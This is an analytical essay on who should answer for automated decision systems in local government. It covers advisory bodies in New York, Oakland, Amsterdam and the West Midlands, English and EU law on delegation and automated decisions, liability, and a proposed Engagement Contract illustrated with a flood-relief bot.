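In 2018, under Mayor Bill de Blasio, New York City launched an advisory task force to study the automated decision systems its agencies used. In 2019, two members, Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas, complained publicly that the city had not given them details of those systems. The task force took almost a year to hold its first public meeting and 18 months to publish a report, according to Route Fifty's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025).

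De Blasio did follow one of its suggestions by creating an algorithms management and policy officer, but in 2022, under his successor Eric Adams, the city cut the post and gave its duties to a new technology office. In 2023 the Adams administration published a plan with 37 goals for the city's use of AI. It later claimed to have addressed 35 of them, although it was unclear how many it had finished.

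The city council has since required agencies to report each year on the automated decision systems they use. In November 2025 it voted unanimously for three bills known together as the GUARD Act. According to the New York City Council's *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office, Other AI Initiatives* (2025), one of them creates an office to audit and regulate agencies' AI tools and investigate complaints from the public. The bill then went to the mayor for signature.

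An office with those powers would do much more than advise. Still, Darío Maestro of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project pointed out before the vote that the bills did not specify audit criteria. A city official had also warned in 2024 that the new office might undo work already under way (citymeetings.nyc, *Feedback on Introduction 199*, 2024).

The city has also been slow to follow advice from the state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, a much stronger source with professional auditors and the authority to inspect the city's records. *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (McDonough, 2026) reports that in August 2026 he found New York had only partially implemented audit recommendations from 2023 on its use of AI.

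### Amending a system and stopping it

In these records, decision-makers accepted advice to amend a system far more readily than advice to stop one. Oakland's council adopted its advisory commission's conditions for years, then overrode the commission when it advised against a system. Amsterdam responded to advice to stop by reducing the number of variables its system used. West Midlands Police did shelve a project, but its predictions were already poor.

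This is roughly what one would expect, since a condition only inconveniences a department, while a refusal ends the whole project. It also gives advisers a reason to be timid. A tenants' panel could raise its score for influence by weakening its advice. It could ask only for things the council will grant, such as a clearer letter to applicants, and never ask whether a machine should rank families at all.

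### Timing, documents, staff and a reply

Advisory bodies seem more able to secure conditions when they are consulted early. Oakland's public works department accepted limits on its dumping cameras because it could not use them without approval. The police already had Flock cameras on the streets when the commission objected, so a refusal might have meant giving up a tool that officers relied on. In Amsterdam, the request for advice came more than halfway through about three years of development, late enough that the team preferred to fix the system rather than cancel it. Wray reports that members of San Jose's privacy task force gave the city's limited consultation on plate readers as one of their reasons for quitting. Five had left between 2018 and 2022.

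Access to documents affects how useful the advice can be. New York's task force lacked details of actual systems, so it could not say which of them should change. Amsterdam's Participation Council heard about each parameter and could object to year of birth, a criticism that a programmer could act on quickly. The West Midlands committee fell between the two. It received technical papers, but in 2021 its members complained that they could not judge a model's ethics without knowing how officers would use it.

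Documents help little if nobody has time to study them, as the missed warning in the West Midlands suggests. The committee recruited statisticians and data scientists after its early meetings, when members without that background could not follow the lab's explanations. But its members are volunteers who meet every three months. Police turnover makes matters worse, because officers often move on after about two years, just when they have learned what the committee wants. In Oakland, the chief privacy officer admitted that his staff were overstretched and that it was hard to argue for more staff while the city could not fill vacancies in other departments.

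A duty to reply would address a different weakness, which is that advice can go unanswered. Under an adopt-or-explain rule, the decider must follow the advice or publish reasons for departing from it. In a small example from the West Midlands in 2020, a member asked for outside lawyers to reassess legal guidance on a project about modern slavery. The request was refused in a published reply, on the grounds that the guidance came from the legal service of two police forces and that there was no known precedent for asking outsiders. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *EC Responses and Advice* (2020) contains both the request and the reply, so readers can judge whether the refusal was reasonable, which they couldn't do if the request had been ignored.

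None of the four is enough alone. DiNapoli's auditors had access and staff, and the city still carried out only part of what they recommended. But the auditors came back three years later and announced the result, which the West Midlands committee can't routinely do. A tenants' panel could easily do something similar by setting a date, when it gives its advice, for the housing director to report back on what she did about it.

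Of these conditions, the duty to reply has the least evidence. The replies of 2020 are the only clear example in the four records, and they show that a force can explain its decision without changing it.

### When the adviser decides

Some people in the West Midlands think the committee has too much influence. One interviewee from the lab or police complained that finished tools sat unused because staff were "waiting for permission", apparently the committee's. The interviewee called this simply wrong, because the decision belongs to the chief constable. Another objected that when the lab brought a model involving drones, committee members asked whether the police should use drones at all.

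The second complaint is weak, because a committee that may not ask whether a tool is a good idea can only suggest refinements. The first is more serious. If the lab shelves whatever the committee dislikes and launches whatever the committee likes, then unpaid, unelected experts are deciding how the police treat people, and the chief constable can say that he followed their advice. Birmingham's safety advisory group shows the result, with the police, the council and the commissioner each saying that someone else is responsible.

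Oakland may have been closer to that position in 2022 than in 2025. When the council almost always agreed with the commission, the commission's approval helped the police a great deal. "If we bless it, their life is so much easier," Hofer told Wray. A resident who disliked the drone policy could vote against a councillor, but the councillor would reply that the privacy experts had approved it. Councillors can't say that about the Flock contract. Seven of them approved it against the commission's advice and after hours of public argument, so voters who object know whom to blame. Being overruled in public was a defeat for the commission, but the arrangement worked as its supporters describe it.

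A long run of agreement is therefore hard to interpret. If the invented council followed its tenants' panel 40 times out of 40, the panel might be excellent or the councillors might have stopped reading its reports. An adopt-or-explain rule makes this worse in one respect, because councillors have to give reasons only when they disagree. As with the housing officer's overrides, the council could also ask for reasons when they agree.

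### A comparison between councils

These four records are too few to establish how often advice works, and they are not a fair sample. They exist because a reporter, a researcher or the city itself thought the cases worth writing about. A panel makes a dull story whether its council quietly ignores it or quietly adopts its sensible suggestions, so it is hard to guess which way the sample leans. Much of the evidence also comes from people who served on the bodies or worked with them.

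In a better test, the housing director would write down what she intended to do with the ranking system and why, then seal the note before the panel gave its advice. After the councillors had decided, someone independent would compare the note with the decision. Any difference would be much better evidence of influence than a director's later recollection. She could cheat by leaving in an obvious fault for the panel to find, but an independent reader should notice this over many decisions.

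The sealed note would miss whatever she had already fixed because she expected the panel's questions. To measure that effect, researchers would need to assign panels to councils at random and compare councils that have one with councils that do not. They could not send half of one council's systems to its panel and compare the two halves, because staff would apply what they learned from the panel to the other half. One group of councils might have no panel, a second a panel that only advises, and a third a panel to which councillors must reply.

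Researchers would also do better to count the faults that remain at launch than the changes councils make, because a count of changes would include trivial edits as well as repairs. Independent testers could examine every system on the day it goes live, using the same set of photographed letters and incomplete forms. Suppose that councils without a panel had fixed the most serious fault in 20% of their systems by launch, and councils with a panel in 40%. About 80 independent systems in each group would give a good chance of detecting that difference. The study would need more than that, spread over dozens of councils, because some systems would come from the same council. Few councils buy many such systems in a year, so the trial would take several years and need a national funder. The sealed notes cost almost nothing, and any council with a panel could start using them at its next referral.

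## What the law allows and whom it makes liable

If the invented council were in England and followed its tenants' panel 40 times out of 40, the councillors might be acting unlawfully as well as avoiding blame. English law limits who may exercise a council's powers, and whoever holds a power is expected to use their own judgement. Courts elsewhere have faced the more basic question of whether a machine's output counts as a decision at all.

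### Who may hold a council's powers

Section 101 of the *Local Government Act 1972* allows a council to arrange for a committee, a sub-committee, an officer or another local authority to carry out its functions. This list does not include a ranking system or an outside panel of tenants. The housing officer may use software to help her decide, but the council cannot give the software the power to allocate a home.

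The list also affects which named person can hold the power. Under section 101 an officer can take the decision alone, but a single councillor cannot, because the English courts held in 1986 that one councillor cannot be a committee.

Most English councils now have an executive, either a leader and cabinet or an elected mayor. Section 101 does not cover the executive's functions, which usually include housing allocation. The Local Government Act 2000 separately lists who may carry out those functions. The leader or mayor may decide personally or delegate to the cabinet, one of its members or an officer, among others. This list also omits software and tenants' panels.

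Parliament can add to these lists. A 1996 order lets councils contract out much of the work of allocating homes, so a housing association could lawfully decide who gets one. In 1998 Parliament went further for social security and allowed a computer to make decisions, provided that an officer is responsible for its operation. This is a limited statutory version of the named-person model, and councils have no general rule like it.

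Under section 101, councillors who delegate the housing list can still decide cases themselves, so they cannot truthfully tell the family that they have no power over the decision.

A panel that only advises raises none of these difficulties. Section 102 of the 1972 Act lets a council appoint an advisory committee whose members need not be councillors. A 1989 Act denies a vote to most non-councillors on committees that can make decisions. The council's choice to let tenants advise but not vote is therefore partly dictated by law.

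### Adopting somebody else's view

A person with the legal power to make a decision can still act unlawfully by leaving the judgement to someone else. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), the leading English example, a company wanted to extract sand and gravel from good farmland. The housing minister refused permission, explaining that his policy was not to release such land unless the agriculture minister had no objection. The High Court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made a decision that Parliament had given to the housing minister.

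The housing minister could have consulted his colleague and given the objection great weight, but he wrongly treated it as conclusive, which lawyers call acting under dictation.

A council that resolved to always follow its tenants' panel would make the same mistake. An adopt-or-explain rule should be lawful, because councillors can still reject the advice if they give reasons. However, they must be free to do so in practice. If the council leader disciplined any councillor who disagreed with the panel, a court might find that the panel had made the decision.

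The same reasoning applies by analogy to software. An officer who must confirm every list unless the system reports a fault is not judging the applications, even if her job description includes judging them. The analogy is imperfect because the agriculture minister had his own view to impose, whereas the ranking system applies weights that the council chose. But the council did not choose to score an unreadable letter as zero, so on that point the officer would be deferring to the supplier's engineers.

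Dictation is hard to prove from a record of agreement, because good advice also produces agreement. Birmingham's football ban shows how unclear the record can be. Hansard records that Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood, in the same statement, attributed the decision first to the city council and then to the safety advisory group. The council could lawfully have relied on the group's expertise, and the group on that of the police, but someone at the council still had to form a judgement. A short note of the reasons would have helped to settle whether anyone did.

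### A letter that nobody had decided to send

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, of which roughly A$335,000 was interest. In 2014 his accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. An officer entered some details into a program that generated standard letters and sent the result without reading it. The letter offered to accept A$839,115.43, which it described as including interest. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed from his bank and paid on time. The tax office later told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed most of the interest.

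In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Full Federal Court of Australia ruled for the tax office by two judges to one. The majority accepted that Pintarich had given the tax office's letter its natural meaning, but held that a decision to cancel interest required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked authority. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) traces the majority's test to an earlier case about a refugee tribunal.

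Justice Kerr dissented because he thought administrative law would be undermined if an official could disown an apparent decision by saying that his letter didn't match his thoughts. He compared the case to an official who dictates a letter, gets back a mistaken version and signs it unread. He thought a court should ask whether the official acted within the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. He also warned that human thought was ceasing to be a normal part of official decisions, and pointed to an Australian law on business names that already lets computer programs decide on an agency's behalf.

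Australia's highest court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018 (The Tax Institute, 2018). The institute's commentator thought the argument about what counts as a decision was of no practical help in running a modern tax system.

The court did not have to decide what happens when an agency deliberately leaves an assessment to a machine, because the program only filled in a letter and never assessed Pintarich's request. Still, the majority's test would be troubling if judges applied it to the housing list. Suppose the ranking system wrote to the family offering a flat, and they gave notice on their damp room. The council could reply that no officer had decided to offer the flat. The Australian ruling does not bind English courts, which can sometimes hold a public body to a clear promise, but the family would have to go to court to find out whether the offer held.

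A private company had less success with a similar argument in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a discount after travelling. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026), but a British Columbia tribunal rejected this and awarded the passenger a little over C$800, including interest and fees. He did not have to prove that the airline had consciously made a decision, only that it had been careless about what it told him.

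### Scores that others rely on

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) took the opposite approach to the Australian majority in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and explained its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions about loans.

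Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include a credit score. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the applicant's score was insufficient. The CJEU therefore held that producing the score was itself an automated decision when the lender drew strongly on it.

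The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If the bank alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain its scoring, and the bank generally would not have had the information to explain it. The family has the same problem when the housing director refers them to a supplier that will not say how its software treats bad scans.

Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depended on the factual finding about how banks behaved. A court considering the housing list would therefore want to know how often officers depart from the ranking. If they rarely do, that would suggest they rely on it heavily. But a conscientious officer may also depart from it rarely, so the court should also ask how much time and what information she has.

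Unlike SCHUFA, which produced scores as a separate business, the housing supplier may process data on the council's behalf. The council would then be the "controller", the party that decides why and how to use personal data, and could not pass its duties to the supplier by calling the score the supplier's decision.

### What counts as human involvement

Article 22 prohibits decisions that meet its three conditions, even if the affected person never objects. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on explicit consent. Exempt decisions may use health data only with suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a substantial public interest with a basis in law. The hospital letter would bring the housing list under this stricter rule.

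A decision still falls under Article 22 if a person merely forwards the machine's answer. European guidelines, quoted in a blog post on automated decisions by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, require a review by someone with "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision". *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* describes what appears to be the same case, in which a platform deactivated accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings without any human assessment. The regulator acted after 171 people complained, and the company could still appeal.

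The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in Britain's version of the GDPR. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

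The Act generally permits such decisions and attaches safeguards to them. The council must tell the person about the decision, let her make representations, let her obtain human intervention and let her contest the result. The tests vary with the body that decides:

| Who decides | When a decision counts as automated | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| A council in the EU | It rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects | A ban, unless an exception applies |
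| A council in Britain | It has such effects and no person was meaningfully involved | Permission with four safeguards, and an extra condition for health data |
| British police | No person was meaningfully involved and the effects are adverse | Similar safeguards, which police may withhold for listed reasons if a person promptly reconsiders |
| British intelligence services | No person had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it | Separate restrictions |

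The intelligence services' test requires only that somebody had an opportunity to intervene. The housing officer has that opportunity every Friday, when she can press "reject" instead of "confirm". The opportunity alone should not be enough for a council, because Parliament chose a more demanding phrase for the test that applies to councils.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces these rules. It mainly asks whether a person has real influence over the decision before it takes effect, with the authority, discretion and competence to change it. In older guidance, the ICO described such a person as weighing up and interpreting the result. An officer who has 67 seconds for each application, and sees the score but not the hospital letter, would struggle to meet either description.

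The sampling scheme makes better use of her time but creates a further legal problem. If she studies 100 applications carefully and releases the other 300 unread, nobody is meaningfully involved in those 300 rankings. A place on the list probably affects a household significantly, because it can determine whether they get a home, so the council would owe those households the safeguards. For applications with medical evidence, the council would also need either explicit consent or both a legal basis for the automated decision and a substantial public interest. It might well satisfy the second option, but it would have to establish this before launch.

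The law also gives the council an incentive to describe a token check as a meaningful one. If the officer's check is meaningful, the special safeguards no longer apply, and the family loses the statutory right to human intervention that it would have had if a machine had decided alone. The ICO (2026) has found evidence that organisations apply the requirement for a meaningful check inconsistently.

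Official advice is still incomplete. The ICO published draft guidance on automated decisions in March 2026, and its consultation closed in May. Mondaq's *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code Of Practice* reports that a statutory code, which courts must take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027. In *AdTech 3.0*, dated 13 November 2026, the ICO still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. Ministers could also change the rules by specifying in regulations which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful, if both Houses of Parliament approve.

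The ICO has moved closer to the idea of a named person for AI agents. In October 2026 it suggested that organisations register each agent to an owner and give it a set purpose and permissions, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026). The suggestion was part of a call for evidence, so it is not yet a rule.

### Why the council usually pays

Under English law, an employer is generally liable for wrongs that its staff commit in the course of their work. If the housing officer carelessly left the family's medical file on a bus, the family could claim against the council, so their compensation wouldn't depend on whether she could pay. The council could in theory then recover the money from her, but employers rarely do this.

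The Public Health Act 1875, which Parliament extended to other council functions in 1976, also protects council members and officers from personal liability for what they do in good faith under their statutory powers. A 2004 order lets councils indemnify them, which means paying their costs and damages. The indemnity cannot cover fraud, recklessness or deliberate wrongdoing.

The family may have trouble getting damages from anyone for the ranking itself. In *O'Rourke v Camden* (1997), the House of Lords held that a homeless man could not claim damages for a council's failure to meet its statutory duty to house him. Someone in his position must instead ask a court to review the council's conduct. The case concerned homelessness, but a judge would probably treat a waiting list similarly.

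Data protection law offers another route. The GDPR requires a controller to keep personal data accurate and to be able to demonstrate that it complies. It calls the second duty "accountability", but a controller can meet much of it by keeping good records, without ever facing the kind of forum Bovens describes. A score of zero for a sick child's medical need looks inaccurate. The law allows compensation for distress as well as financial loss, and the claim would be against the council as controller. Article 26 of the EU AI Act also places its duties on the deployer, not the overseer.

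A supplier may also face claims. Blycha and colleagues cite *Mobley v Workday*, in which a federal court in California in 2024 allowed a claim that a company selling AI screening software had acted as employers' agent to proceed. The court did not decide whether the company was liable. In the EU, a new product liability directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but only for certain kinds of harm, such as injury or damaged property. A long wait for a home would not by itself give a family a claim under the directive.

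American officials have a different protection, qualified immunity, which blocks damages claims under federal civil rights law unless the official violated a right that was already clearly established. Cities lack this immunity, but they are liable only if their own policy or custom caused the violation. Even when officials lose, they seldom pay. Joanna Schwartz's *Police Indemnification* (2014) found that police officers had paid about 0.02% of the money that people recovered in civil rights cases against them, and that governments had paid nearly all the rest.

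These protections are useful because few people would agree to oversee a ranking system if they could lose their house over one missed letter. They also mean that a named person answers for a decision mainly by explaining it and, if she was at fault, by facing consequences in her career.

### When a named person might pay

The clearest route to personal liability in England is misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong that requires bad faith, not just carelessness. In *Three Rivers v Bank of England* (2000), the House of Lords described two forms. In one, an official uses public power intending to injure someone. In the other, she knows that she is acting unlawfully and that the act will probably injure the claimant, or is recklessly indifferent to both risks.

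An officer who overlooked the hospital letter would be safe. A director would be in more danger if she had read three reports that the system ignored medical evidence, knew that the law required her to consider that evidence, and ordered staff to keep confirming the lists. The good-faith shield and the indemnity might both fail to protect her. Written warnings to an executive can therefore later help to prove what he or she knew.

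Under a harsher rule that Parliament has since abolished, an auditor could make English councillors personally repay money that the council had lost through their wilful misconduct. The most famous case was that of Shirley Porter, the leader of Westminster City Council, who had backed a policy of selling council homes in marginal wards to people thought likely to vote Conservative. In 2001 the House of Lords restored a surcharge of more than £26 million, and she settled for £12.3 million in 2004. The rule required deliberate wrongdoing, so it would not have made a leader liable for honestly buying a bad ranking system.

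Staff may be criminally liable in a more ordinary situation. In Britain, knowingly or recklessly disclosing personal data without the controller's consent is an offence, subject to some defences. An employee who secretly pasted a family's case notes into a personal chatbot account, against the council's instructions, could be fined.

Finance executives are more specifically accountable under the Senior Managers regime, but no equivalent covers English councils. Hansard records that Mahmood told MPs in January 2026 that the Birmingham affair showed the need for a duty of candour on public officials. A bill to create one, known as the Hillsborough law, was then still before Parliament. Such a duty would suit an executive better than liability for an AI system's errors, because executives can control whether they tell the truth about those errors.

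An AI system's unpredictability is a weaker excuse for negligence than it sounds. Blycha and colleagues argue from cases in several countries that the legal test is whether someone could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it happened. On that view, a director could be liable for this letter without foreseeing that the software would misread it, if she could foresee that it would misread some letters. The researchers promote their own system for registering AI agents, which gives them a reason to stress the legal risk, but the principle is well established and closely resembles Thompson's rule about ignorance.

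### What a community body risks

A tenants' panel may be an unincorporated association, which in English law is a group of people who have agreed on some rules. Such a group has no legal existence apart from its members, so it cannot own property or sign a contract in its own name. If the panel's chair hired a specialist to test the ranking system and the promised grant never arrived, the specialist could demand the fee from the chair, and perhaps from others who had authorised the contract.

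Online communities have faced the same problem on a larger scale. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group whose members usually vote with digital tokens on how to run shared software or money. The founders of one trading platform transferred control to such a group, later called Ooki DAO, apparently hoping that regulators could not act against it. In 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an American financial regulator, sued the DAO and delivered the papers through its website's help chat and an online forum. A federal judge in California accepted that the regulator could sue the DAO as an unincorporated association. Nobody defended it in court, and in 2023 the judge ordered it to pay $643,542 and shut down its website.

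The judgment was against the group, not each member. But the regulator had treated people who voted with their tokens as members who could be personally liable, and one of its commissioners objected. Her objection has some force, because making voters liable favors members who take no interest in what their community does.

Investors in Lido DAO, which runs a service for holders of the cryptocurrency ether, faced a more direct threat when a man who had lost money on its tokens sued. In November 2024 another federal judge in California ruled that he had plausibly alleged that Lido was a general partnership and that three large investment firms were partners in it. Each partner can be liable for the partnership's debts. The judge dismissed the claim against a fourth firm because it did not allege enough involvement. At this early stage the judge assessed only the allegations and made no findings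 about what the firms had done.

Members of a tenants' panel are much less likely to be held liable as partners than members of a DAO. A partnership requires people to carry on a business for profit, and the tenants share no profits. They also give advice, whereas a DAO's token holders make decisions. The cases matter more to an online community that controls a treasury and lets members vote on how a moderation system operates. Such a group can protect its members by forming a company or charity. Since 2024, Wyoming has also offered a legal form that gives a qualifying non-profit DAO an identity separate from its members.

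The US Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 generally shields volunteers for non-profits and public bodies from liability for ordinary carelessness, but not for gross negligence or deliberate harm. It does not protect the organisation. Britain has no equivalent general immunity. The 1875 Act covers people who act under a council's direction, which does not clearly describe an independent panel. The council should therefore confirm in writing that its insurance covers the panel's members.

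Rules on openness depend on how the panel was created. If an English council formally appoints it as one of the council's committees, it must usually let the public attend and publish the agenda in advance. An informal panel may escape those rules. In California, the Brown Act covers advisory bodies that a city creates by formal action, and it forbids a majority of members to discuss the body's business through a chain of private emails. Under that law, the West Midlands committee would struggle to keep discussing its advice in private.

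Openness conflicts with the family's privacy. A panel may need the hospital letter to understand the zero score, but the letter should not be read aloud in an open meeting. The council could remove names and show members a typical bad scan instead, though neighbours in a small town might still recognise a couple with two children in one damp room. Members who publish such details could face a claim for breach of confidence, even though their advice on the system created no liability.

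### The family's remedies under each arrangement

Whoever the council makes responsible for explaining the decision, the family should begin with housing law. The Housing Act 1996 requires an English council to give reasonable preference to people who need to move on medical grounds. Applicants may ask which facts the council has considered and request a review of its decision about them. If the reviewer compared the letter with the score, the council would probably correct the ranking within weeks.

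If the council refused, the family could seek judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. They must normally apply promptly, and no later than three months after the events they complain about, but they discovered the mistake after five months. They could ask for more time or challenge the most recent Friday list, though the earliest lists may be hard to challenge. If the court ruled for them, it would usually order the council to decide again, and it would be unlikely to take back homes from families who had already moved in.

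If the housing officer is the named person, the family knows whom to ask, but the council remains the defendant. The family could argue that she ignored the child's illness or let the system decide for her. Naming her would help mainly because she could give evidence about what she saw and how long she had to decide. Realistically, she would not have to pay damages unless she had known of the fault and acted in bad faith.

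Placing the duty on the chief executive doesn't change the defendant either. He is an officer, so the council can lawfully give him the power to decide. An elected mayor could also hold it under the 2000 Act. To succeed against the chief executive personally, the family would have to prove he knew the lists were unlawful. Vaguely knowing that software makes mistakes would not be enough. They might do better with the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, who can recommend an apology and a payment without proof of bad faith. The council may refuse to pay, but it would have to consider the ombudsman's report.

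If a tenants' panel advised the council, the family's legal position depends on what the councillors did with the advice. If they considered it and made up their own minds, the family's claim is against the council, not the panel. If they had bound themselves to follow it, the family could rely on *Lavender* and ask a court to quash the decision on the ground that the panel had really made it. The panel's members would probably not be liable to the family. The council would then have to decide again, and it could lawfully choose the same system if the councillors exercised their own judgement.

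## Dividing the duty among person, executive and community

The family's legal claim is against the council, even though somebody else gives them the explanation. So the law already splits the duty to answer, and a council can choose how to divide the rest. Someone has to take on each of four duties: watching the system and stopping it when necessary, explaining a wrong decision, correcting it and paying for the harm, and judging how those with the other three duties behaved.

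The housing officer is best placed to watch the system and stop it, because she sees the list every Friday before any homes are allocated. The chief executive can correct an error and compensate the people it harmed, but he shouldn't judge a system he bought. A tenants' panel can question him in public, though it meets too rarely to catch a bad list in time.

### The Engagement Contract

The fullest worked design for such a division comes from Civic AI, a project by Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, and Caroline Green, a researcher at the University of Oxford. They propose that every significant AI system should run under a published Engagement Contract, one page long if possible, with four headings:

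- Scope: what the system is for, what it is not for, which data it uses and when the operator deletes them.
- Obligations: how quickly the operator must deal with problems of each severity, and who is accountable.
- Brakes: what triggers a pause or a return to earlier rules, who may order one and how long emergency powers last.
- Remedies and record: how the operator corrects errors and compensates people, what money it has set aside, and a log of every change.

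Each promise in the contract has a single named owner. Nobody may hold a duty without the budget, access and power to pause that it requires, and the system may not launch until everyone with a duty has them. Giving a housing officer only 67 seconds per application would therefore be a reason to delay the launch.

The contract also includes an adopt-or-explain rule for recommendations from an assembly of residents. If the operator departs from a recommendation, it must publish its reasons and offer a remedy to the people affected.

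An independent board of community members, subject specialists and lawyers oversees all this. It can pause the system or veto high-impact changes, but it must publish its reasons and declare conflicts of interest.

### The flood-relief bot

Civic AI illustrates the contract with an invented city that uses a "flood-bot" to decide relief claims. The city promises to decide claims about people's livelihoods within 48 hours. It must pause the bot if denials "spike >25%" in any district, and withdraw a rule if appeals against it exceed 20%. A participation officer is responsible for these promises, publishes a list of them and signs a weekly statement on whether the city has kept them.

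An assembly has recommended several ways for claimants to prove where they live. The team accepts a utility bill, an employer's letter or a neighbour's statement. It rejects bank statements, citing the risk of excluding people, and offers a sworn statement at a kiosk instead.

The bot refuses 31% of claims within 24 hours in a district of night-shift workers. One of the refused claims is from Elena, who has no paper lease. The board pauses the bot, the city rolls back its rule on 30-day proof, and emergency payments go out on terms that the city can later reverse. People whose claims the bot wrongly refused receive a late fee, an apology and faster handling. A reserve funds their claims the same day. After six weeks the bot's mandate ends and its records go to the housing office.

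Civic AI adds a way to test new rules in stages. The bot first runs a new rule for a week without acting on it, then applies it to 10% of livelihood claims, and the city withdraws the rule if appeals exceed 15%. If the bot cannot read a document, it sends the claim to a human caseworker instead of guessing. That safeguard might have prevented the family's zero if the software had recognised that it could not read the hospital letter.

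All of this is a proposal. Civic AI describes its work as something between a manifesto and a set of operational guides, and a book is due in 2026. The invented case shows how the parts fit together but cannot show whether they would work.

The bank statement example also shows that a weak explanation can satisfy the rule. If any one proof is enough, accepting bank statements as well would not shut out people without an account. The team may have feared that caseworkers would come to expect bank statements, but it would need to say so. Civic AI measures the share of recommendations that the operator has either adopted or answered with a published reason and remedy, so an operator could reject every recommendation and still score 100%. The project also wants suppliers' pay to depend partly on this rate. A council should at least publish the shares adopted and answered separately, and let the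 panel reply to the operator's reasons.

### The thresholds against real disaster relief

"Spike >25%" could mean that the bot refuses more than a quarter of claims, in which case 31% is enough for a pause. It could also mean that refusals rise by more than a quarter above their usual rate, in which case 31% is enough only if the usual rate was below about 25%. If the usual rate was 28%, the bot could go on refusing people like Elena.

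A fixed ceiling of 25% on refusals would probably stop a real relief programme on its first day. *Disaster Assistance* (2020), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that between 2016 and 2018 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) found 36% of the applicants referred to its main aid programme for households ineligible because of insufficient damage. After the July 2025 floods in Texas, 3,752 of 10,645 applications had led to aid by the end of September, according to GAO's *Disaster Assistance High-Risk Series*. The comparison is rough, because not all the others were refusals and FEMA pays for different losses than the flood-bot does. A trigger based on a rise in refusals would be more sensible, but in the first days after a flood nobody knows the usual rate.

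The appeals threshold has the opposite problem, because it might never be reached. GAO found that only 3.5% of applicants appealed, and about 30% of those succeeded. Even if every appeal had come from the 36% of applicants with insufficient damage, only about one in ten of that group would have appealed, which is half the flood-bot's threshold. A particularly bad rule could provoke more appeals, but officials told GAO that some survivors took the agency's letter as a final refusal and gave up.

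Tenants appealed less often than homeowners (1.5% against 5.0%). Elena is presumably a tenant, so a trigger based on the number of appeals would protect people like her least. FEMA has since simplified its appeals process, but SBP (2025), a disaster-recovery charity that helps people appeal, still put the share of survivors who appeal below 5%.

The 48-hour promise looks achievable for simple payments. FEMA took 37 days on average to make its first award, but only 1.7 days to approve a one-off emergency payment of $500. A city could promise the same speed for a flat sum, but it could hardly do so for a claim that requires a house inspection.

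In a small district, chance alone can push the refusal rate high enough to trigger a pause. Suppose a district submits 16 claims a day and the bot usually refuses 20% of them. Five refusals would make the rate 31%, and five or more would occur by chance on about one day in five. With 200 claims a day, the rate would exceed 25% by chance on only about one day in thirty. The contract should therefore require a minimum number of claims before a percentage can trigger a pause.

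For the housing list, the council could count applications that include a hospital letter but score zero for medical need. It would then see a sudden rise on a Friday, without waiting for a family to discover its place on the list and complain.

### Who sets the thresholds, and who might abuse them

Civic AI would have residents' assemblies set the conditions for a pause slowly and carefully, so that operators can then act quickly within them. An earlier version of the contract, also published by Civic AI, says that the community, not the supplier, should define how severe each kind of harm is. That is wise, since a supplier would prefer a threshold its product never reaches. But residents will need a statistician to explain how the thresholds would work in a district with 16 claims a day. In England, given the limits on delegation, an elected member should formally adopt the thresholds that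 a panel proposes.

Whoever draws the districts also has a good deal of power over the pause. If Elena's neighbourhood is part of a large district, its 31% can be averaged down to 22%. Civic AI says it has not settled who should draw local boundaries or who may take a problem to a higher level.

People could also trigger pauses dishonestly. Civic AI warns of "weaponised appeals", in which someone floods the system with complaints to disrupt the service. AI has made this easier. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collected 84 cases in which officials or reputable outsiders attributed a surge in demand on a government service to AI. Some German social courts, for example, largely blamed AI-generated claims for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025. The data cannot prove that AI caused the surges, and in nearly all the cases people used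 AI to write text and submitted it themselves.

A small local issue can bring a council a surge of AI-assisted submissions. RadicalxChange's *Building the Canals Before the Flood* describes how supporters of a go-kart track in Sydney used AI to help send the city council 3,682 submissions about the track's lease. The previous record was 800. Many of the supporters may have been sincere, which makes the problem harder than catching fraudsters.

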